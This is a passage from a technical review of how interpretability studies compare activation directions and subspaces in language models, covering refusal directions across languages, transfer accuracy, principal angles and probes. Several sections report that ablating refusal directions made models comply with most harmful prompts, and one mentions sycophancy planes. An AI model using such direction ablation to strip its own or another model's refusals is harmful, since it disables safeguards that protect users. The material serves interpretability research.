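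Two studies that compared different kinds of refusal in English found very different cosines. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of questions that the model can't answer with refusals of unsafe requests. It reports the highest cosine between the two directions at any single layer, which was 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares nearly the same two concepts in Qwen3-4B, but takes each direction from the layer where it changed the model's behaviour most, and reports a cosine of 0.19. A third direction, for declining ambiguous questions, had cosines of 0.16 and 0.09 with the other two.

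Itai and colleagues' directions come from layers 17 and 19, and directions often change a lot over two layers. In the risk-taking study, the cosine between a direction and its version two layers away was about 0.5. Even if the layer gap halved the cosine here too, the same-layer value would be about 0.4, still far below 0.7, so the choice of layer can't be the only explanation. The models and prompts also differ.

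Taking the maximum inflates the result whenever the entries contain noise. Suppose that the true cosine is 0.3 everywhere in the grid, and that sampling error adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so suppose 240 entries amount to 20 independent ones. The largest of 20 normal values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected maximum is

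0.3 + 1.87 × 0.1 ≈ 0.49

The chance baseline therefore has to use the maximum over the grid too.

A simple remedy is to choose the layer and position using half of the prompts, then measure the cosine there using the other half. This removes the bias from noise, but the score still describes only the most favourable layer. If the true cosine is 0.8 at layer 12 and 0.2 at layer 25, the maximum of 0.8 is accurate for layer 12 but misleading as a summary of the model.

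Son and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the peak layer from the same data, and treat their significance test for it as a diagnostic only. A more serious problem is that the test can't provide evidence of alignment. It randomly swaps the two kinds of refusal within each matched group of prompts, recomputes the cosine and counts how often the result is at least as high as the real value. Swapping mixes both kinds into each average, which makes the averages more alike, so if the two directions differ at all, the swapped cosines should mostly be higher than the real one. A better test would swap refused prompts with their harmless counterparts, separately for each kind of refusal, and take the maximum cosine over the layers each time.

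### Do the two language studies conflict?

The papers conflict less than their titles imply. Belarusian, the new language in which the model refuses most often, fits the universality claim. The claim doesn't cover Bashkir and Tajik, because the model hardly refuses in them. Layer numbers aren't directly comparable because the models differ in depth. Layer 12 is 38% of the way through Llama and layer 30 is 63% of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, while the Bashkir peak lies at 73% to 83%.

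Yoruba is the only language with frequent compliance in both studies, and the studies disagree about its direction. Wang and colleagues describe the directions as approximately parallel in all the languages they plotted, including Yoruba, while Ivanova reports that the Yoruba direction diverges. Model size might explain the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues used the 7B version of Qwen2.5 for the comparison. But their plots are weak evidence, because they show the activations in only two dimensions and the arrows for the directions are illustrative, according to a note. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular, but a plot of their first two coordinates would show the same arrow for both.

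The low cosine for Bashkir has at least three possible explanations:

- The model may represent refusal differently in Bashkir.
- There may be little refusal to represent. When a model complies with 88% of harmful prompts, the difference in means mostly compares two sets of prompts that it answers. Wang and colleagues discard harmful prompts that the model is inclined to answer, but in Bashkir this would leave few prompts.
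- The estimate may be too noisy, as it was for some of the Yoruba sentiment directions. Ivanova computed confidence intervals for the compliance rates but not for the cosines.

Translation errors could contribute to the last two, because a translation that loses the harmful meaning leaves nothing harmful for the model to refuse. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

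The peak at layers 35 to 40 would be evidence against pure noise if it were well above a baseline that accounts for picking the highest layer, but it wouldn't prove that refusal happens later in Bashkir. The grid varies only the Bashkir layer and keeps the English direction fixed at layer 30, although the English direction also changes with depth. "The same signal, but later" would be a good description only if the Bashkir direction at layer 38 resembled the English direction at layer 30 more than the English direction at layer 38. Comparing every English layer with every Bashkir layer would test this.

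### What matched prompts have in common

Two directions can also be similar because the prompts behind them differ in similar ways. Son and colleagues tried to control for this with 213 groups of four prompts. Each group has a question that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, a question that it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. All four have nearly the same wording and topic. In the example that the researchers gave to the language model that wrote the answerable versions, the prompts ask for the phone number of:

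- a character from a novel (declined for lack of knowledge)
- a named person in the user's apartment building (declined for safety)
- the Library of Congress (answerable)
- the building's management office (answerable)

Son and colleagues compared the raw activations to test whether shared templates caused the similarity. They reasoned that if templates alone were responsible, the two kinds of answerable prompt should be at least as similar to each other as the two kinds of refused prompt. In Llama-3-8B, the average cosine was 0.938 between the answerable prompts and 0.898 between the refused ones, and the answerable prompts were more alike at every layer in all six models. These results match the prediction, so they don't rule out templates as the explanation for the similarity between the refused prompts, although the researchers conclude that they do.

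Subtracting the answerable prompts is a stronger safeguard than this comparison because it largely cancels the template's contribution, but it doesn't remove features that change along with refusal. In the example, both declined prompts ask about an individual and both answerable ones ask about an institution. This difference probably recurs throughout the data, because the instructions for writing the answerable versions recommend public institutions for both kinds. Both refusal directions would then include a direction for "individual rather than institution", which would raise their cosine.

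Itai and colleagues also matched each declined prompt with an answerable one from the same template. But their knowledge prompts are trivia questions about real or invented names, while their safety prompts are instructions to do something harmful or harmless. The changes between paired prompts have less in common across these two kinds, which might be one reason the cosine is much lower.

A researcher could measure how much the edits matter by making the same change in prompts that the model answers either way. For example, they could find the direction that separates questions about famous people from questions about institutions, and take its cosine with each refusal direction. A high value would mean that the 0.70 to 0.79 isn't specific to refusal.

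Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a "common direction" halfway between the two, and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers follow from the cosine, so they aren't additional evidence. If two unit vectors have a cosine of c, the halfway direction makes half the original angle with each, so the projection is √((1 + c)/2) and the remainder is √((1 − c)/2). For c = 0.70 these are 0.92 and 0.39, and even for perpendicular vectors (c = 0) the projection is 0.71.

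The language studies have a similar confound, because their harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, which can differ in style, length and subject. Wang and colleagues translated the same collections into every language, so these differences may appear in every language's direction and could explain some of the parallelism between languages. The relevant baseline would be the similarity across languages of a direction computed from two translated harmless collections.

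### From cosine to transfer accuracy

A direction from one language may still be useful in another when the cosine is low. To calculate how useful, suppose that in the target language the activations of each class are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the class means are s apart. The best direction v runs from one mean to the other. Along another unit vector u with cos(u, v) = c, the means are only cs apart, but the noise still has a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold halfway between the means, a text gets the wrong label when its noise exceeds cs/2 in the wrong direction. The accuracy is therefore

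Φ(cs/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x.

| Separation s | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 62% | 69% | 84% |
| 4 | 58% | 73% | 84% | 97.7% |
| 6 | 62% | 82% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 69% | 93% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

A direction's angle to the best one matters less when the classes are easier to separate. At s = 6, a direction 73 degrees away (c = 0.3) still classifies 82% of texts correctly.

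High transfer accuracy therefore doesn't imply a shared direction. If probes trained on French and Thai each make an angle of 45 degrees with the best English direction, on opposite sides of it, they are perpendicular to each other. Yet at s = 6 each one classifies 98% of English texts correctly. The formula is only a guide, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. A study can still estimate s from the accuracy within a language and calculate the transfer accuracy that a given cosine should produce.

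Conversely, a shared direction can have poor transfer accuracy if the threshold is wrong. Suppose the best direction is identical in English and Bashkir, but all Bashkir activations lie further along it by t standard deviations. If a researcher keeps the English threshold, the accuracy in Bashkir is

½ [Φ(s/2 + t) + Φ(s/2 − t)]

With s = 6, the probe's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 75% at t = 3 and to 50% at t = 6. At t = 6, the probe labels nearly all Bashkir texts harmful because they score above the English threshold, even though the ranking of harmful and harmless texts hasn't changed.

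The remedy is to report AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, along with accuracy. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026), a study of detecting when a speaker has finished, reports AUROC across languages and compares a threshold set in the target language with one carried over unchanged. It also defines a transfer gap, the mean AUROC within languages minus the mean across languages.

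### Transfer that works better in one direction

The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, but transfer accuracy can depend on which set the probe is trained on. Son and colleagues found that probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, while those trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts. A transfer gap averages over both orders, so it would hide this difference.

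The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend more than knowledge refusals on a component common to both. Part of the asymmetry in transfer has a simpler explanation, which is that the knowledge prompts are easier to classify. In Llama-3-8B, probes tested on the kind of refusal they were trained on were 94.7% accurate for knowledge and 81.8% for safety, which correspond to separations of 3.2 and 1.8 in the equal-noise model. The transfer accuracy of 84.7% from safety to knowledge then implies c ≈ 0.63, which predicts about 72% from knowledge to safety. The observed accuracy was 58.9%.

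Unequal separation would account for about half of the gap. A threshold that is off by 1.4 standard deviations for the safety prompts could produce the rest, without any asymmetry in the directions. Comparing AUROC values for both orders would test this.

### Easy and difficult harmless prompts

The choice of harmless prompts can matter more than the measure. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) examines probes trained to detect harmful requests in English and tested on requests in other languages. When the harmless prompts come from an unrelated collection, the probes transfer well even to languages with little training text. This may mean that the model detects harm equally well in these languages and fails to refuse mainly because of poor calibration, such as a misplaced threshold.

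The researchers then used harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mean AUROC fell by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in languages with abundant training text, 0.042 in those with a moderate amount and 0.276 in those with little. A misplaced threshold can't lower AUROC, so calibration isn't the whole explanation. With the easier prompts, the probes could apparently succeed by using features such as topic or style. This makes the confound in the language studies more worrying, because their harmless prompts also come from a separate collection.

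Both language studies also measured how well harmful and harmless activations form separate clusters, with the silhouette score. For each text it compares the average distance a to texts in the same group with the average distance b to texts in the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

In Ivanova's data the silhouette score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. A low score doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The score uses distances over all dimensions, so variation unrelated to harm lowers it. With s = 6 and equal noise in 200 dimensions, a is about 20 and b about 20.9, which gives a score of 0.04. The best direction would still classify 99.9% of the texts correctly.

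### Transfer of the effect on refusals

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a direction from one language affects refusals in another, by intervening on the models' activations. Suppressing refusals with the English direction sharply increased compliance with harmful prompts in every language, including Yoruba, where it rose from 57% to 87% in Gemma-2-9B. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, but the Yoruba direction had little effect in most other languages. Strengthening refusals with the English direction in Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

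Ivanova's results show the same dependence on the source language. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-14B complied with when each direction was used to suppress refusals.

| Source of the direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
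| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik is high from the start, so there is little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

This puts all languages on one scale, but it magnifies noise when the starting value is high. For the Belarusian direction on Bashkir prompts, Δ is 0.13. The 95% interval for compliance after the intervention is 86.9% to 92.1%, which corresponds to a Δ from −0.08 to 0.35, even ignoring the error in the starting value.

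Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusals in any language. This fits the Bashkir direction on English prompts, where both Δ and the cosine at layer 30 are close to zero. It doesn't fit the Tajik direction, since the table implies a Δ of 0.30 on English prompts and 0.63 on Belarusian ones. Refusals in both languages had plenty of room to increase, so the ceiling can't explain the mismatch. The Tajik direction considerably affects refusals in English even though it is nearly perpendicular to the English direction at layer 30.

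## Arithmetic subspaces in Llama compared by principal angles

Some concepts need more than one direction. If a model places the twelve months around a circle, month number m has two coordinates, cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12). The first coordinate alone can't separate February from October, because it is 0.5 for both. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) define a concept in an image classifier as a subspace with as many dimensions as it needs, with a single direction as the simplest case.

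In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and only later converts 14 into February. The model represents the sum n on several circles at once, at the angle 2πn/T on the circle with period T, where T is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The numbers 4 and 14 share a point on the circle with period 10 but are opposite each other on the circle with period 20. Each circle takes up two dimensions, except that period 2 needs only one because it just separates even from odd, so the six periods together fill 11 dimensions.

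The researchers also tested whether the model uses the same subspace for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. They used principal angles because a single cosine can't measure how closely two subspaces align.

### Fitting a subspace to each variable

Each question has three variables: a starting point (August), an offset (six) and a result (February). Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each variable at the last token of the prompt. This method learns a matrix R whose k columns span the subspace. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

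To test a candidate subspace, the researchers run the model on two prompts and copy the part of the activation inside the subspace from one to the other:

h = h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ is the activation from the prompt the model is answering, and h₂ is the activation from the other prompt. Suppose the model is answering "two months after April" and the other prompt is "six months after October". Copying only the starting point should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October. Training adjusts R, but not the model, to make these expected answers more likely. A successful fit is therefore evidence that the subspace affects the model's answers, which a difference in means or a probe does not provide by itself.

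The researchers fitted R on 3,584 pairs of prompts per task and tested it on 512 others. The table shows the best fits at layer 18.

| Task | Example | Dimensions for start, offset and result | Predicted answers after copying the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | six months after August | 8, 8, 8 | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | three days after Friday | 8, 8, 8 | 98.3% |
| Hours | four hours after 13:00 | 16, 14, 16 | 94.3% |
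| Addition | 6 + 8 | 16, 15, 16 | 96.6% |

The search covered up to 8 dimensions for every task, and up to 16 for hours and addition, where 8 weren't enough. For plain addition, copying either of the two numbers gave the predicted answer only 62% to 64% of the time, so the subspaces for those numbers are less reliable than the one for the sum.

### Computing the angles

Let A and B be matrices whose orthonormal columns span two subspaces. Any vector of length 1 in the first subspace can be written as Ax, where x has length 1, and any such vector in the second as By. Their cosine is

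(Ax) · (By) = xᵀ(AᵀB)y

The largest possible value of this expression is the largest singular value of AᵀB, so that value is the cosine of the first principal angle. The other singular values give the later angles. The whole computation has four steps:

1. Turn the vectors that span each subspace into orthonormal columns.
2. Multiply to get AᵀB.
3. Compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … There are as many as the smaller subspace has dimensions.
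4. Take θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

The result doesn't depend on which orthonormal basis the researcher picks for each subspace. Probe weight vectors need to be orthonormalized first, because the vectors for different classes usually aren't perpendicular and don't have length 1.

For example, the xy-plane and the xz-plane share the x axis and are otherwise perpendicular. The only nonzero entry of AᵀB is the 1 for the shared axis, so the singular values are 1 and 0 and the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

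Researchers usually reduce the angles to one number. Feucht and colleagues average the cosines. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, average the squared cosines. Vielhaben and colleagues use the Grassmann distance, which is commonly defined as

√(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

with the angles in radians. The next table compares these scores for the planes that share a line and for two other pairs of planes, which need a fourth dimension.

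| Pair of planes | Cosines | Smallest angle | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Grassmann distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared line | 1, 0 | 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| Both angles 45° | 0.71, 0.71 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Both angles 60° | 0.50, 0.50 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.48 |

The smallest angle is 0 for the planes with a shared line, the same as for identical planes. Their mean cosine is the same as for planes 60 degrees apart in every direction, and their mean squared cosine is the same as for planes 45 degrees apart in every direction. The Grassmann distance separates all three pairs, but it grows with the number of dimensions, k. It is 2.22 for two perpendicular planes and 6.28 for two perpendicular 16-dimensional subspaces, so a value of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing k. Listing the individual angles avoids these problems.

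Planes that almost share a line occur in practice. Sharma and colleagues compared how chat models handle five categories of request that the models may refuse, such as requests for phishing emails or copyrighted text. They fitted a plane to each category and another, the decision plane, to directions that track whether the model refuses or complies. In Llama-3-8B, the first angle between a category's plane and the decision plane was 6 to 10 degrees, but the second was 80 to 88 degrees. They repeated the analysis for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims. For claims about geography, history, mathematics and science, both angles were between 7 and 24 degrees. The smallest angle alone would make the two experiments look alike, although only the sycophancy planes nearly coincide with their decision plane.

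### How close random subspaces are

Suppose that A and B span independent random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Each entry of AᵀB is the dot product of two random vectors of length 1, so its square averages 1/d, as for single vectors. The matrix has k² entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing by the k singular values gives the expected mean squared cosine:

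(k² × 1/d) / k = k/d

For two random subspaces of dimension k in a d-dimensional space, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles is k/d, which is about 0.004 for k = 16 and d = 4,096. The mean cosine is much larger, because squaring shrinks small numbers. When k is small compared with d, the cosines spread roughly between 0 and 2√(k/d), and random matrix theory gives an average of about 0.85√(k/d). Here the average is about 0.05 and the upper limit is 0.125, with the largest of the 16 cosines typically just below that limit.

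The smallest angle is therefore misleading on its own. Two random vectors in this space have an average absolute cosine of 0.0125, while the closest pair of directions in two random 16-dimensional subspaces has a cosine of about 0.12. The cosine is higher only because there are more directions to choose from. Someone comparing the smallest angles of subspaces with different dimensions could mistake this increase for a closer relationship.

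For subspaces of unequal dimensions m and n, the expected mean squared cosine is the larger dimension divided by d. An 8-dimensional and a 16-dimensional subspace therefore have the same expected value, 0.004, as two 16-dimensional subspaces.

As with single vectors, these values assume that every direction is equally likely. If the activations at a layer occupied only 60 dimensions, two random 16-dimensional subspaces within them would have a mean squared cosine of 16/60 ≈ 0.27, a mean cosine of about 0.45 and a smallest angle of around 30 degrees.

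### The rise around layers 16 to 20

Feucht and colleagues computed the mean cosine between different tasks' subspaces at each layer, separately for the start, the offset and the result. The mean cosine for the result rises around layers 16 to 20 and is far above the value for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. The subspaces for the start and the offset also overlap well above chance just before the model combines the two.

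The random pairs are a weak baseline, partly because the researchers started each fit inside the leading principal components that account for at least 90% of the variance in that task's activations. If those components are similar across tasks, the subspaces overlap more than random pairs even before training. A fairer baseline would draw random subspaces from the same components.

The early layers provide something close to this. The result appears at the last token only around layer 18, so any overlap in an early layer comes mostly from the fitting procedure and the general spread of the activations. The rise in overlap from the early layers to the middle ones is therefore better evidence of a shared subspace than the difference from random pairs, though the spread of the activations can also change with depth. Low overlap in an early layer isn't evidence that the tasks represent the result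 differently there, because little of the result is present yet.

The strongest evidence comes from copying results between tasks. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into any question about months at layer 18, the model tended to answer February. Copying from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. Copying from months into addition gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers after copying, so the subspace at layer 18 holds the sum and the model computes the month later.

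These copies used the union of the two tasks' subspaces, which has up to 24 dimensions for months and addition. They show that later layers can use a result from another task, but not that the overlapping directions contain all of that result. Copying only along the directions with the smallest principal angles would test this.

### Too many dimensions, too few, or one subspace inside another

The mean cosine depends on k, and the fitting procedure doesn't determine what k should be. Training rewards the right answer and doesn't penalize a column of R that has no effect on that answer. If two tasks use the same 11 dimensions and each 16-dimensional fit adds 5 unrelated ones, the mean cosine is only about 0.7. Using too few dimensions can also lower the mean cosine. Two 8-dimensional subspaces of the same 11-dimensional space must share at least 5 dimensions, but they can be perpendicular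 in the other 3, which would give a mean cosine of 0.63.

Sharma and colleagues chose k by its effect on behaviour. They measured a model's tendency to refuse as the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". They then removed one category's subspace from the activations and recorded the average change in this difference for that category and for the other four.

| Dimensions removed in Gemma-2-9B | Change for the same category | Change for other categories |
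|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

A third dimension increases the side effects without increasing the effect on the intended category, so they chose two. Two is a compromise, because a single dimension has the smallest side effects relative to its intended effect. The table covers only one layer of one model, and a different k could work better in another layer or model.

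When two subspaces have different dimensions, a score of 1 means that the larger one contains the smaller. The month subspace has 8 dimensions and the addition subspace has 16, so there are 8 cosines, and all of them would equal 1 if the addition subspace contained the month subspace. Dividing the sum of the squared cosines by 8 gives the share of the month subspace that lies in the addition subspace. Dividing it by 16 gives the share of the addition subspace that lies in the month subspace. With full containment, these shares would be 100% and 50%.

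We would expect containment here. The weekday task has sums no greater than 21, so it doesn't require the circle with period 100, and the directions for that period overlap substantially only with the addition subspace.

The neurons that write to these subspaces seem to show the same relationship. For each neuron in the feed-forward part of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues took the vector d that it adds to the residual stream and computed

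‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

The cosine between d and the closest direction in the subspace exceeded 0.4 for 28 neurons in addition, 26 in hours, 16 in months and 15 in weekdays. All but one of the neurons for the cyclic tasks were among the 28 for addition. Setting those 28 to zero lowered accuracy from 95% to 24% in addition and from 81% to 37% in months for offsets of up to a year.

Some of the difference in counts may come from the subspace dimension k, because an 8-dimensional subspace captures less of an arbitrary vector than a 16-dimensional one, so fewer neurons pass the same threshold. But the addition neurons missing from the month and weekday sets all have long periods. This pattern is hard to explain by k alone and supports real containment.

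### The same subspace with a different code

Principal angles compare the spaces that vectors can occupy, regardless of which vectors the model uses. This matters in the weekday task. When the researchers copied the task's result into an addition prompt, the output was usually 4 higher than it should be if Monday counts as 1. A sum of 6, for example, produced 10, so the model seems to represent Monday as 5.

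On the circle with period 10, adding 4 rotates every point by 144 degrees. If months and weekdays both use this same circle, with January at 1 and Monday at 5, both principal angles between their planes are 0. But the direction from January to February and the direction from Monday to Tuesday differ by 144 degrees, so their cosine is −0.81. Someone who compared only these directions might conclude that the model orders weekdays and months in nearly opposite ways, while someone who compared only the subspaces would miss the shift and predict the wrong number after a copy.

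The shift isn't fully understood. In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues moved the activations along sine and cosine directions they had fitted on addition. The weekday results were most consistent with Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers call this part of the evidence messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

Two tasks can also use different parts of one subspace. If the activations vary almost entirely along the first axis of a plane in one task and along the second axis in the other, the planes are still identical. A measure that includes the activations would detect the difference. *Keep It CALM*, by Park, Lee and Shim (2026), computes the share of the embeddings' squared length that lies inside a subspace. Computing a similar share for each direction, after subtracting the mean activation, would show which directions each task uses.

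### Resampling the refusal subspaces

Later basis vectors are often much noisier than the first. Suppose a researcher keeps the top two principal components, but the second and third have almost the same variance. The second may have the larger variance in one half of the data and the third in the other half. The two planes then share the top component and are otherwise perpendicular, like the planes in the first example, so their mean squared cosine is 0.5 even though both halves come from the same distribution. The split-half comparison for directions therefore applies to subspaces too, with an overlap score in place of the cosine.

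Park and colleagues measured this noise in the text encoder of an image generator, which converts a prompt into vectors. For each of seven unsafe categories, such as violence and hate, they drew two separate samples of 5, 10 or 20 terms and fitted a subspace to each sample. The angles between the two subspaces were large for small samples and shrank as the samples grew. Each category had only 30 terms, but their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions they spread over, was about 22, so any small k leaves out much of the variation.

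They then compared the unsafe categories with two reference groups, unrelated harmless categories and groups of dog breeds. The angles between unsafe categories were similar to those between the unrelated categories, while the angles between groups of dog breeds were clearly smaller. Using both references is more informative than using random subspaces alone because they show typical scores for related and unrelated concepts.

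Sharma and colleagues checked their refusal planes by bootstrapping the training texts. Before fitting each plane, they removed two directions that track the decision to refuse. The table gives mean squared cosines at the eighth layer from the end.

| Model | Same category, resampled texts | Different categories | Random planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.538 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.306 | 0.0005 |
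| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.0005 |

The researchers call the planes stable because the values in the first column are 700 to 1,500 times those for random planes. The second column is a better comparison than random planes. In Mistral-7B, a category's plane is hardly closer to its own resampled version than to the plane of another category. Independent samples would probably agree even less than bootstrap samples. The overlap between categories in Mistral could therefore be about as high as noise allows, and the data don't show that the categories have different subspaces.

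Overlaps for individual pairs vary widely around these averages. In Gemma-2-9B, deceptive requests and requests for sexual content have an overlap of 0.69, while harmful requests and requests for sexual content have an overlap of only 0.06. Since 0.69 is well above the average self-overlap of 0.402, the planes for those two categories are probably much less noisy than the rest. Reporting the self-overlap for each category would show which low values reflect real differences.

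The planes also show only how individual requests depart from the average difference, not the average difference itself. For each request, the researchers subtract the activation under an instruction to follow safety policies strictly from the activation under an instruction to comply. They then centre these differences, which removes the average, and compute the principal components. Two categories could therefore have the same difference-in-means direction and still have perpendicular planes.

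Overlap predicted the side effects of an intervention only moderately. Across pairs of categories and the last 12 layers, its rank correlation with the size of the side effect was 0.46 in Llama-3-8B, 0.31 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. One reason is that overlap is symmetric but the effects are not. In Gemma, removing the plane for requests against platform policy lowered the preference for refusing harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the plane for harmful requests lowered the preference for refusing requests against policy by only 0.21. The researchers also removed planes that still contained the decision directions, so the overlap scores describe somewhat different planes.

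### Principal angles between training checkpoints

An earlier study, *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), compared subspaces over training time instead of across tasks or layers. The researchers trained linear probes on copies of BERT saved between the start of training and 2 million steps. They did this for nine tasks, including identifying parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. A probe has one weight vector per class, and the researchers treated the space spanned by these vectors as the task's subspace.

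Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, when the probes improved fastest, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees between consecutive checkpoints. Late in training they still turned by 5 to 20 degrees. The part-of-speech probe had long been close to its final score by then, so its subspace kept turning while its score barely changed.

Retraining the probe can by itself change its weights, so the angles between consecutive copies include some noise. The late angles suggest that this noise accounts for at most 5 to 20 degrees late in training, so most of the earlier 45 degrees is probably real movement. The noise could be larger early in training, when the information is harder to read. Training two probes on separate halves of the texts at each saved copy would show how large the noise is at each stage.

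The researchers also compared copies of BERT that had started from different random weights. At the same training step, the angles between their subspaces were always above 80 degrees, which is close to chance. In BERT's 768-dimensional activation space, random subspaces have an average angle of about 82 degrees for the 20 classes of the topic task and 88 degrees for the 2 classes of the sentiment task. There is no reason for models with different starting weights to use the same coordinates for the same information, so we would expect angles near 90 degrees even if the models had learned equivalent representations. A meaningful comparison would first require a map that aligns the models' activations.

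CCA measures angles between spaces of samples instead of directions in activation space. It doesn't need matching coordinates, but it needs activations for the same texts on both sides of the comparison. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose principal angles because their nine tasks use different texts, and comparing probe weights doesn't require shared texts.

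## Whole-layer similarity and concept transfer across languages in Gemma

Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, compared English with twelve other languages in Gemma 4 31B, a chat model from Google. At layer 19, all twelve had similar scores on SVCCA, a measure of whole-layer similarity, ranging from 0.62 to 0.69. The researchers also trained a probe on English sentences to classify them as being about a city, a language, a food or a landmark. At the same layer, the probe classified 71% of Danish sentences correctly but only 26% of Yoruba ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Danish and Yoruba had nearly the same SVCCA scores, 0.69 and 0.68, so those scores don't show that the English probe works in Danish and fails in Yoruba.

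### Twelve languages at layer 19

The researchers inserted 44 names, half African and half Western, into 37 sentence templates to make 1,628 English sentences. Another Google model translated these into nine African languages and into Danish, Finnish and Quechua. The researchers represented each sentence by its average activation over all tokens.

| Language | Accuracy of the English probe | Angle with the English direction | SVCCA | Procrustes score |
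|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 71% | 26° | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 61% | 75° | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 55% | 42° | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Amharic | 54% | 54° | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Quechua | 51% | 51° | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Somali | 49% | 72° | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Hausa | 44% | 69° | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Zulu | 40% | 84° | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Wolof | 38% | 50° | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Songhai | 38% | 52° | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Igbo | 33% | 69° | 0.68 | 0.63 |
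| Yoruba | 26% | 76° | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The accuracies are for names left out of the probe's training data, because a name like Bamako is spelled the same in English and Hausa, and a probe that had memorised English names could recognise them in a translation without detecting the concept of a city. Said and Shock also tried a split in which the same names occur in training and testing. Compared with that split, holding out names lowered the stronger transfer scores but left the broad pattern across layers unchanged. The held-out test covers at most 40 names, and the probe probably tends to get all sentences about one name right or all of them wrong, so differences of a few points between languages mean little.

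The angles measure differences by region, while the probe classifies type of thing, such as city or food. For each language, the researchers computed the difference in means between sentences with African names and sentences with Western names, then measured its angle with the English version. Swahili and Yoruba have almost the same angle, 75 and 76 degrees, but the probe's accuracy differs by 35 points. Because the two measurements are for different concepts, this gap isn't evidence that cosine and transfer disagree. A fair comparison would need a probe for Africa versus West, or the angles between the directions for cities, foods and so on.

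The regional directions of the African languages are closer to one another than to those of the three other languages. At layer 19, the mean cosine is 0.746 between the directions of two African languages and 0.345 between those of an African language and one of the others. All the directions come from the same translated sentences, so they share some sampling error, but this should raise both averages. Translation quality could explain part of the gap, and no independent human check of the translations is reported.

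Gemma may encode entity type in Yoruba even if the transfer score is low. SVCCA and the Procrustes score both subtract each language's mean activation, but the researchers applied the English probe without adjusting it. A uniform shift of the Yoruba activations could therefore lower the probe's accuracy to chance, like the misplaced threshold in the Bashkir example. Subtracting each language's mean before applying the probe would test whether such a shift explains the low score.

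### CCA and SVCCA

A whole-layer score compares two tables of activations, X and Y. Each table has one row for each of n texts, with each column's mean subtracted. In the Gemma study, X contains the activations for the English sentences and Y contains those for their translations.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the tables in three steps:

1. Find a direction w for X and a direction v for Y such that the scores Xw and Yv have the highest possible correlation across the texts. This is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁.
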